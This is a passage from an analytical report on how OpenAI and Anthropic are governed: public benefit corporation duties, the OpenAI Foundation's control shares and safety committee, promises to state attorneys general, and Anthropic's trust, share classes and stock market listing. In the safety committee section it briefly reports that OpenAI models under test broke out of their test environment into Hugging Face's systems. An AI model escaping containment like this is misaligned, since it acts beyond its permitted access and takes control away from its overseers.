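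Critics reply that protecting directors who want to pursue the mission does not make unwilling directors pursue it. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt of UCLA goes further in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, a paper on OpenAI whose abstract appears on LexBlog. He argues that Delaware designed the form for businesses that were adding a public purpose, and so protected directors who gave up some profit for it. OpenAI started with a public purpose and added the pursuit of profit, so in his view the same protection now covers directors who move away from the mission. He adds that OpenAI's purpose is too broad for a judge to measure their decisions against.

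Many legal scholars want tighter rules for listed PBCs, but Dammann urges lawmakers to hold off because companies and their lawyers are still learning how to use the form. Companies that want stronger commitments can already write them into their charters, though those most likely to do so need them least. A charter can require outside certification and public reports, and can make a failure to balance interests count as a breach of the duty of loyalty.

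Stricter reporting would address Murray's findings only if it came with a penalty. Fan and Nguyen instead propose amending corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. In the doubtful model example, such a committee would make it harder for directors to release the model without reading the test results and would leave a record for a stockholder who sued, but the committee could still read the results and approve the release.

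Letting outsiders sue would answer the critics more directly, but companies could then use lawsuits to delay competitors' products, and judges would have to decide how much safety is enough.

Goldblatt doubts that even a much tighter law would address the most serious risks. Commercial pressure can build for years without requiring a formal board decision, a government can compel a company to act, and a chief executive can bypass the board. He thinks a company's structure can expose such failures and attach consequences to them, which would help federal regulators, but the rules those regulators would need do not yet exist.

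## How the OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI

Stockholders can do little to control a public benefit corporation's directors through lawsuits, so control of OpenAI lies mainly with the OpenAI Foundation, which chooses OpenAI's directors. The Foundation gained its present rights on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed what it called a recapitalization, which replaced the old ownership claims on the company with new ones.

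### Who got what

The Foundation received 26% of OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $130 billion at the time, and Microsoft received about 27%. All shareholders now hold ordinary stock with no cap on returns. The Foundation also received a warrant that, according to OpenAI, entitles it to additional shares if the company's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from the campaign behind the April 2025 open letter, compares these terms with the earlier ones. The nonprofit reportedly owned about 2% of the company in 2023, but it had a right to all profit above the caps. In January 2025, press reports put its proposed stake at about $30 billion, less than a quarter of what it eventually got.

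Whether the Foundation made a good trade depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Matt Levine estimated that the old caps added up to about $272 billion.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share under the old caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | 0 | $52 billion |
| $368 billion | $96 billion | $96 billion |
| $1 trillion | $728 billion | $260 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2,728 billion | $780 billion |

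The table leaves out the old 2% stake, the warrant and the effect of later share sales. Any new investors under the old system would also have had their own caps. Even so, the Foundation probably gave up a great deal of money if OpenAI succeeds spectacularly. In return, it got a stake it can sell now. Outsiders cannot determine whether the exchange was fair to the Foundation because OpenAI has never published the caps or the full terms of the warrant. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, hired the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal before she decided not to oppose it.

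Microsoft is no longer OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, according to Fortune (2025), but OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. OpenAI can therefore use other suppliers more easily than in 2023, when dependence on Microsoft helped defeat its board, though an order of that size still ties the two companies together. Microsoft also keeps access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. The earlier contract excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights, which left the nonprofit free to decide that nobody should sell it. Not For Private Gain considers losing that option one of the worst parts of the deal.

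### The shares that choose the directors

The Foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of shares called Class N (unrelated to Anthropic's stock of the same name). These shares carry the sole right to appoint the company's directors, as well as the power to remove them. Others own 74% of the company's stock. Fortune (2026) described this as the Foundation having "ceded 74% control", but the Foundation could sell half of its ordinary stock and still appoint the whole board.

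Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its governance guidelines;
- sell itself, or sell a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N shares, or create most kinds of new stock that can vote for directors;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of the Class N shares.

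Other stockholders can resist the Foundation only by voting to remove directors. Removal takes two-thirds of the votes, and the other stockholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. If the Foundation owns 26% of the stock and votes against the removal, holders of about 90% of the remaining shares would have to agree. If it sold down to 10%, they would need only about 74%. The Foundation would fill the empty seats in either case, but the threat of removal may make directors less willing to annoy other stockholders.

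The Foundation's board can also give up the Class N shares. Besley and Ghatak's argument for giving control to whoever cares most works only if that owner can commit to keeping control, and the Foundation's commitment is incomplete. The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or a cut in its Class N rights, which gives the state time to go to court.

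The greater weakness is that the two boards have nearly the same members. At the recapitalization, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. If the Foundation wants to overrule a company decision, most of the people voting will have taken part in that decision.

OpenAI says separate boards would fragment its governance. The overlap does help the Foundation learn about the company's plans early, because its directors sit in the company's own meetings. The board of 2023, by contrast, seems to have known too little about how staff and Microsoft would react to Altman's firing. But the overlap also reduces the Foundation's independence considerably. Transformer noted that the directors largely defer to Altman, and experts quoted in San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart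 Deal with CA Attorney General* expected the company to find many ways to end up in charge.

### The Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has no seat on the company's board, but he can attend all of that board's meetings without a vote and receives the same information as its directors.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company is supposed to give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI has not published that contract or the September 2024 board resolution that defines the committee's powers, so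 outsiders don't know exactly which decisions need its approval.

A second safeguard changes the balancing duty. On safety and security, the company's charter requires directors to consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests. In the earlier example of a model that might help criminals attack a hospital, directors of an ordinary PBC could release the model for the revenue and win in court, but OpenAI's directors would violate the charter if they released it for that reason.

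The rule removes one motive from the discussion, but directors can still reach the same decision for a different reason. They could argue that releasing the model benefits humanity because doctors will use it, or because a less careful rival's model would otherwise take its place.

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked the company to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said the company had not resisted. This is the best public evidence that the committee uses its power, although Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the public does not know which models were delayed, for how long or why. Two formal requests could mean that the committee is firm but the company is usually careful, or that the committee rarely objects.

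The committee also has little help overseeing the company. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to assist them. Although the committee can halt the company's releases, Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

A veto over public release can also come too late. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The committee's remit also covers development, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether staff told the committee about earlier escapes.

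### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

Jennings and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, decided not to oppose the recapitalization after OpenAI made nearly the same commitments in both states. Not For Private Gain, whose reviewers had opposed the restructuring from the start, counts 20 commitments. It checked them in September 2026, often without access to the relevant documents.

| Commitment | Reviewers' finding, September 2026 |
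|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them | In place |
| The company has the same mission as the Foundation and publishes the OpenAI Charter, its 2018 statement of principles | In place |
| The Foundation's directors owe their duties to the mission and the public | No known breach |
| The Foundation approves major changes to the company | No known breach |
| The company's directors consider only the mission on safety and security | In the charter, but doubtful in practice |
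| The safety committee stays with the Foundation and can halt releases | It has delayed models; its contract is secret |
| The committee's chair sits only on the Foundation's board | In place |
| Within a year, a second Foundation director leaves the company's board or joins only the Foundation's | Not yet; two new directors had joined both boards |
| The company gives the Foundation staff, technology and services free of charge | Doubtful; the terms are secret |
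| Most of the company's directors are independent | Disputed |
| Independent directors run the audit, pay and nominating committees | Unknown |
| The company publishes a yearly report on its progress towards the mission | None yet; the first was due soon |
| OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others | Partly met |
| Directors on both boards take yearly training in their duties | No known breach |
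| Foundation directors meet the state twice a year, and executives do so quarterly | Nothing public |
| The Foundation gives notice before major changes of control | No known breach |
| Both headquarters stay in California (California only) | In place |

Several of these commitments go further than PBC law, which requires only a report to stockholders every two years. The OpenAI Charter also includes an unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI must publish the promise and use the Charter's principles. Not For Private Gain argues that the promise does not legally bind the company because it is missing from the certificate of incorporation.

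People dispute the directors' independence partly because the company's own board decides who counts as independent. Altman is the only director who works for OpenAI. But David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined the board in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to feature them on its website. If they want the newest model quickly for their companies, they may be poor judges of whether to delay its release.

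### Who can enforce a charity's purpose

Members of the public cannot sue OpenAI merely for neglecting its mission. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere.

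If the Foundation's safety committee approved a dangerous model because its members wanted the revenue, an attorney general could sue them for betraying the charity's purpose. The attorney general could also act if the Foundation did not remove company directors who were undermining the mission. Patients who never bought anything from OpenAI would then have someone to act for them, which they would not have at an ordinary PBC.

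| | Stockholder's suit | Attorney general | State ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Holders of 2% of the stock, or of $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less | Elected officials in Delaware and California | The government |
| Whose interests count | The company's and its stockholders' | The public's, as the charity's purpose defines them | The public's, as the government sees them |
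| What they can do | Ask a court to find that directors failed to balance interests | Ask a court to enforce the charity's purpose or OpenAI's commitments | Make the decision themselves |
| Who gets the profit | Stockholders | The Foundation gets its share and must use it for charity | The government |

An attorney general has neither residual control nor a residual claim. She can object to a decision, but she cannot run the company, and she usually learns about decisions after they are made. Under the old structure, the nonprofit managed the whole business, so her powers over the nonprofit reached further. According to Not For Private Gain, the new arrangement may still produce more supervision in practice, because OpenAI must now meet regularly with state officials, who can enforce specific promises. California can also hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review a proposed change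 of control.

The states have their own interests in OpenAI, however. California's agreement opens with praise for the thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year that OpenAI brings to the state, and it requires OpenAI to keep its headquarters there. An official who took OpenAI to court would put some of that at risk. Government ownership would make such a conflict worse. According to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, OpenAI discussed a possible federal stake with the Trump administration. OpenAI proposed that several AI developers each hand over 5%, which for OpenAI would be worth about $43 billion at the $852 billion valuation of its March 2026 funding round. The government would then gain from OpenAI's growth but could not appoint any directors.

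Elon Musk, a co-founder who had given OpenAI about $38 million, tried to enforce the original purpose himself by suing Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of "stealing a charity". After a three-week trial in Oakland, the jury deliberated for less than two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the verdict. According to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), the deadlines for his claims had passed between August 2021 and August 2022.

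The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose (International Business Times, *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*, 2026), and OpenAI's structure stayed as it was. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. His side's appeal there that summer was in a different case, in which his company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. If he does appeal, he will have to overcome the time limit before any court considers whether OpenAI betrayed its purpose.

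California's investigation lasted a year and a half and ended with the October 2025 agreement. Bonta said his office would not oppose the recapitalization in court, according to TipRanks. The agreement has no end date, and the state can sue over it in San Francisco. It is based on information that OpenAI supplied, so Bonta could reconsider if that information proved incomplete.

### A charity whose wealth is one company's stock

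The Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million. It ended the year with $140.2 billion of OpenAI stock and rights to another $26.8 billion, probably through the warrant, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times report on the Foundation's tax filing. The $167 billion total made it the largest American charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion.

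The OpenAI Foundation's spending has grown sharply since 2024. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, when the company took over most of the work. In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million and received $4,433 in donations. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025 and promised $25 billion for health and AI resilience without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it pledged at least $1 billion within a year. By December it had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

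A billion dollars is about 0.6% of the Foundation's assets at the end of 2025. A private foundation with the same assets would have to spend about 5% of them a year, or more than $8 billion, but the Foundation is exempt because it is a public charity. Not For Private Gain argues that the slow pace is odd, since Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Defenders can fairly answer that an organisation that made its first full-time hires in March would waste much of the $8 billion if it tried to spend that much in a year.

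The nondistribution constraint stops the Foundation's directors from keeping money the Foundation makes from OpenAI, but they may still want more of it for grants. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) argues that the more the company succeeds, the more the Foundation will have for its philanthropy. The directors could therefore see a release that makes OpenAI richer as a way to do good.

Suppose a release would add $40 billion to OpenAI's value and do $50 billion worth of harm to outsiders. The Foundation's 26% share of the gain would be $10.4 billion. An investor who cares only about money would support the release however great the harm. A Foundation director who counts the harm in full would oppose it if she thought each dollar of grants did a dollar's worth of good, but would support it if she thought each dollar did five dollars' worth, because the grants would then do $52 billion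 worth of good.

If she is right about the grants, releasing the model is also best for society, since the other stockholders gain as well. Her stake leads her to the wrong decision only if she overrates the grants or underrates the harm. The constraint is therefore still useful, because she has to weigh the money against the harm instead of simply taking it. But people who run charities tend to think highly of their own grants, and nobody can easily check whether a new research programme will be worth five times its cost.

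The Foundation's wealth should make further profit less tempting. Glaeser and Shleifer expected each extra dollar of surplus to tempt a nonprofit's founder less than the one before. If the Foundation spent $1 billion a year, its current wealth would last well over a century, so another $10 billion would hardly change its grants. This argument is weaker while nearly all of that wealth is in OpenAI's stock, because a large fall in the share price would shrink every future programme. Selling some stock would reduce the conflict, and the Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors through its Class N shares.

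The warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to favor risk. Suppose a careful strategy is certain to raise the share price ninefold over 15 years, while a risky one has an equal chance of raising it sixteenfold or leaving it unchanged. The Foundation's original $130 billion stake would grow to $1,170 billion under the careful strategy and to an average of $1,105 billion under the risky one, so the Foundation would prefer the careful one. If the warrant also pays $65 billion for each multiple of the original share price above ten, the risky strategy averages $1,300 billion, and the Foundation would prefer it.

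These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published the real ones. Not For Private Gain objects that the warrant rewards speed. But OpenAI's description suggests that the payment depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years. If so, the Foundation would earn just as much from a company that reached the same price slowly, and the warrant would reward risk more than speed.

The Foundation's grants can also bypass the constraint. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft seem to have paid for their partnerships from company funds. If OpenAI would otherwise have done the same, the Foundation's money saved the company that expense, and the other stockholders received most of the benefit without a payment that looks like a dividend.

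The AI resilience programme has a similar conflict, since its most valuable research might expose faults in OpenAI's models. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba leads the programme, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). He knows the technology better than most grantmakers, but outside researchers may reasonably wonder whether he will fund work that embarrasses his former colleagues.

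Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the grants are only part of the charitable question and that whether the product serves humanity is equally important. On that view, a year of careful oversight could do more for the mission than the whole grants budget, though it would not appear in the tax filing as an achievement.

### Does the mission come first?

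Critics wrote to the attorneys general in 2025 that a public benefit corporation would have no enforceable duty to put its mission first. Not For Private Gain contrasted this with the old structure, which explicitly ranked commercial interests below the mission. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI told the California attorney general that a petition from nonprofits and labour leaders contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. OpenAI later promised that the mission would always guide safety decisions.

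The final terms partly support both sides. The company's directors must put the mission first on safety and security, but on other matters they may balance it against profit, as in any PBC. Among those other matters, Not For Private Gain worries about lobbying, because a company could weaken a safety law without making any decision about its own models. OpenAI has not published its definition of "safety and security", so the limits of the stricter duty are uncertain. The campaigners also want to know whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

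Another complaint is that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return. The scholar Alnoor Ebrahim argued in Fortune that such changes signal that profits now matter more to OpenAI than the safety of its products. The change may reflect how OpenAI's leaders think, but the wording of a tax return has little legal force. The Foundation's directors must still follow the mission in its certificate of incorporation, which the agreement with California left unchanged. Delaware's attorney general describes that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

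### The planned stock market listing

By June 2026 OpenAI had raised more than $185 billion and would reportedly spend over $100 billion more than it earned by 2029, according to the Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI’s IPO plans mean for the future* (2026). On 8 June it announced that it had confidentially filed to go public, but said this might take a while because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

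In November Brockman said he thought OpenAI would be ready to go public in 2027, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). By 1 December the company expected to list in the first half of that year. Meanwhile, it was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors showed less interest than it expected, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

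If OpenAI listed its stock, far more stockholders could sue over the balancing duty, because the minimum holding required to sue is lower for listed companies. Most new stockholders would probably care more about returns than about the mission. The Foundation could also sell stock to fund grants much more easily, but each sale would make it slightly easier for the other stockholders to remove a director the Foundation wanted to keep.

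The Class N shares should remain in place after a listing, because nobody can weaken them without the Foundation's consent. Investors could still ask for that consent as a condition of buying shares, as they demanded an end to the profit caps in 2024. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm publicly that the Foundation will keep its power over the board after the listing and the safety committee's secret contract will remain in force.

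## Anthropic's trust, founders' share and stock market listing

Anthropic went public in November 2026, before OpenAI. No charity controls it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, chose most of its directors. Anthropic's seven founders, who each own stock worth about $20 billion, control most of the votes on nearly everything else.

### Why Anthropic created a trust

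When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, its reasoning began with the general public, whom contract failure theory leaves out. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company, but the public has no contract with it and no way to charge it for harm. Anthropic thought that AI might affect outsiders on an unprecedented scale before laws caught up. Because Anthropic was a PBC, its directors could weigh those effects, but only stockholders could elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic therefore made the trust a stockholder with the right to choose directors and almost no claim on profits.

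The idea for Anthropic's trust goes back to 2021, when the documents for an early funding round provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee". Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who drafted the later design as the company's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Most trusts exist to benefit particular people, but this one is a Delaware purpose trust, which pursues an aim, in this case the same one as Anthropic's. The trustees' duty therefore extends beyond safety. Like the directors, they must see that the company combines profit with its mission and the interests of the people it affects.

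Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute; Kanika Bahl, who runs the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, which works on AI safety; and Zach Robinson, then interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US. Serving trustees choose later ones after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Terms last one year, so trustees regularly decide whether to reappoint one another. Trustees may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, since one who owned stock could lose money by backing a costly precaution.

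Only Shah, the chair, remains from the original trustees. Matheny and Christiano had left by the spring of 2024, and a comment on the LessWrong copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* complained that the trust had replaced neither. Lichtenberg lists the other trustees as of October 2026 as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

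The trustees may ask the company for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, although it can refuse to protect customers' confidential data or avoid clearly unreasonable expense. They also get advance notice of certain major steps, such as a transfer of most of the shares or of a sufficiently capable model. Decisions about testing and releasing models are more frequent, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it did not expect the trust to intervene in day-to-day matters. It wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events and on whether its leaders had an incentive to check new models for catastrophic risks.

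### How the trustees gained a majority of the board

At first the trustees could elect one of five directors. That number would rise to two and then three as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic argued that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that its effects on outsiders grow as it matures. The charter set the last step for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board found that the company had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic raised the money quickly, and AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* put the last step in November 2024.

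The trustees were slow to use their right to elect directors. They were supposed to elect the first in the autumn of 2023, but Anthropic did not announce the election of Jay Kreps, a technology executive, until May 2024. Parallax's *The Trust*, an unsigned web page, dates the trust's board majority to 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, became its fourth director.

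The trust soon lost its board majority. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026). The trust had chosen three of the six remaining directors. The charter let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties on any matter where he had no conflict of interest. The trust therefore went more than four months without the majority it had a right to.

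Stockholders could also change the trust without the trustees' agreement. Anthropic called this a "failsafe" and explained that a new kind of institution rarely comes out right at the first attempt. The required vote rose as the trustees' power grew, and either of two kinds of vote was enough:

| Period | Single vote | Separate votes, all of which must succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Until November 2025 | 75% of all votes | A majority of the founders' voting common stock, of the early investors' Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock |
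| From November 2025 | 85% of all votes | 75% of the founders' voting common stock, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |

The trust's own shares and other investors' non-voting shares did not count. From November 2025, outside investors could not use the failsafe through the separate votes unless the holders of most of the founders' stock agreed. They could not win the single vote either if the founders held more than 15% of the votes and voted together.

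A charter amendment affecting the trust also needed the votes of 75% of the directors, or six on a board of seven, so two directors loyal to the trust could have blocked it. Loops, who read the charter after a September 2026 amendment, found no provision for removing the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and concluded that any such provision must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Morley and colleagues had written that the charter and the trust agreement share amendment procedures, so the same thresholds probably applied to the trust agreement.

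### Five classes of stock

Anthropic prepared a new structure for its listing. Its prospectus describes five classes of common stock, and only Class A was for sale to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, 49.9% in total on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
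| T | The trust, which has one share | Elects and removes the "Class T directors", a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company that the seven founders own, which has one share | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

A non-voting Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so Amazon could sell its stake to investors who would then have votes. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million Class N shares, a stake of roughly 5%, went to a Public Benefit Fund that belongs to Anthropic. The stake was worth about $70 billion at the listing price but gave the fund no votes.

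Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, no matter how many ordinary shares they still own. If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of the public's Class A stock. New stock cannot dilute the Class F share. At most companies with a powerful founder, a founder who sells stock eventually loses control, but Anthropic's founders could give away nearly all their shares and keep control.

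### Who decides

| Decision | Trustees | Founders | Public stockholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electing directors | Elect three and nominate a fourth | Can decide the vote on three, and probably control the committee that must approve the fourth | Cannot outvote the founders |
| Dismissing the chief executive | Can act only through directors | Can act only through directors | Cannot force it |
| Changing the charter | Their directors can decline to propose a change | Can pass or defeat an ordinary change | Cannot outvote the founders |
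| Overriding or dissolving the trust | Their consent may not be necessary | Can do it together with the employees, on Mowshowitz's reading | Cannot do it alone |

According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a repost of a news report, the trust elects three of Anthropic's seven directors outright, and the founders' votes can decide another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control. If this is right, the trustees and founders share control of the seat that could break a tie. Press reports usually say instead that the trust elects four of the seven directors.

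Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to run a nominating committee, but it exempts "controlled companies". Anthropic qualifies because the trust elects most of its board. According to a Reuters report on KSL, Anthropic is using the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to take part in choosing the trust's own fourth director, which the rule would have prevented.

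The trust cannot fire the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the trustees wanted to remove Dario Amodei, who is also a director, they would have to persuade four of the seven directors to vote for it. If Amodei sat out the vote, the trust's three directors could only tie it 3–3 unless the seventh director joined them. The trustees could replace any of their three who refused, but not the seventh. Had the trust been able to fill four seats freely, it could have replaced directors until it had a majority for dismissal.

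The board has to propose any charter amendment, so the trust's directors could block an ordinary one if they held a majority. The founders could also block it with their 50.1% of the votes. Giving up PBC status would need the same approvals, unless the new charter sets a higher requirement.

The override is harder to determine because it has depended on private documents. Anyone can get the certificate of incorporation from Delaware, and the prospectus is public, but in early October loops counted three agreements that Anthropic had not published. The trust agreement governs the trust and could contain further rules on choosing trustees. A voting agreement might oblige the trust to appoint particular directors. The third agreement sets out investors' rights. Loops thought Anthropic might publish the first two as part of the listing.

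### The listing

Anthropic sold about 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed, and raised $81.3 billion. The Tech Portal calls the basic offering the largest on record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June. Anthropic raised another $26 billion in a private sale to AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting shares it may still have to issue, for instance to holders of stock options.

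The prospectus warned buyers that holders of Class A stock would generally be unable to change the result of any vote, and that the company might delay or abandon profitable opportunities because of its public purpose. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports a further warning that the trust and the founders may have different interests from other stockholders.

Anthropic's listing fits Weiss's view that only very sought-after start-ups can have an outside guardian. It gives little evidence on whether investors pay less for such a company, because nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without the trust. Investors are also used to founders with extra votes. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that American technology companies that listed with several classes of stock since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points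 over three years. That may be because strong companies are better able to insist on such terms.

Even after the listing, Anthropic must still find most of the money for its commitments through revenue, borrowing or further stock sales. At the end of September it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, and had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that $895 billion, $69.8 billion was due within a year. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter.

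Anthropic also has "superstakeholders", investors that it depends on for supplies. The six companies in the private sale all make chips or rent out computing power. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock at the listing price. Their lack of votes limits their formal power, but Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board in 2023 either, and its job offers still helped reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman.

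### When the founders leave

The founders' share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven founders in the founders' company. The founders would then lose their 50.1% of the vote, and ordinary stockholders would elect the directors whom the trust does not choose.

The board would also be divided into three groups of similar size, with one elected each year for a three-year term. Companies once widely used staggered elections to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer could not replace the whole board at one meeting. A buyer cannot take control of Anthropic's board while the trust elects a majority, so staggering would matter most if the trust had lost that power.

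The trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders are gone, which would give great power to a group that picks its own successors. If the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions, but that duty alone would do little to restrain them.

### Votes with and without a stake

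The seven founders together own about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some stock options, or roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of that equity. In the earlier example of a product release that adds $40 billion to the company's value and does $50 billion of harm to outsiders, each founder would gain about $570 million, or about $114 million after the pledged gifts.

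A founder who weighs harm to others at half a cent in the dollar would count the damage as $250 million. She would support the release if she kept her whole gain of $570 million, but oppose it if she counted only the fifth she would keep after her pledge. If she cares as much about the causes she supports as about her own wealth, the pledge would not change her decision, because she would still count the full $570 million. The OpenAI Foundation's directors have a similar problem with their grants.

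The founders' reasons for releasing a model may have little to do with money. Anthropic says that its safety research depends on building frontier models, and that building them depends on commercial success. A founder who believes this may see a profitable release as good for safety. She could be right, but the belief gives her little reason to see revenue and caution as opposed, even when they conflict.

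Trustees have the reverse problem, because they have no share of the profit. In the earlier example of a manager choosing between profit and hidden harm, a manager whose share was too small blocked useful products. If a release would add $40 billion in value and do $1 billion of harm, a trustee loses nothing personally by opposing it. Her only reason to count the gain is her duty to balance the stockholders' interests with the others.

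The trustees also have little reason to hurry because they have no stake. Their late appointments and the seat that was empty from May are consistent with this, but experienced directors without conflicts of interest may also be hard to find in an industry that sells to, buys from and competes with Anthropic.

The prison model gave the best result when a contractor kept his profits and a guardian with no share in them reviewed every cost cut. Anthropic divides the money in a similar way, but its trustees choose directors and do not review decisions, so the review depends on the board. The members of the board's safety and risk committee are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official whom the trust also appears to have chosen.

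### Guardians who fail both sides

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School worry more about a hybrid's protected mission guardians going too far than about profit overriding the mission, which is the usual fear of hybrids' critics. Their paper, summarised in Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and the governance risks of 'self-appointed mission guardians'* (2026), compares OpenAI and Anthropic with the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's.

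When Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's integrity and social mission. The board largely chose its own members, and Unilever's investors had no direct control over it. For about twenty years, the two sides kept their disagreements mostly private.

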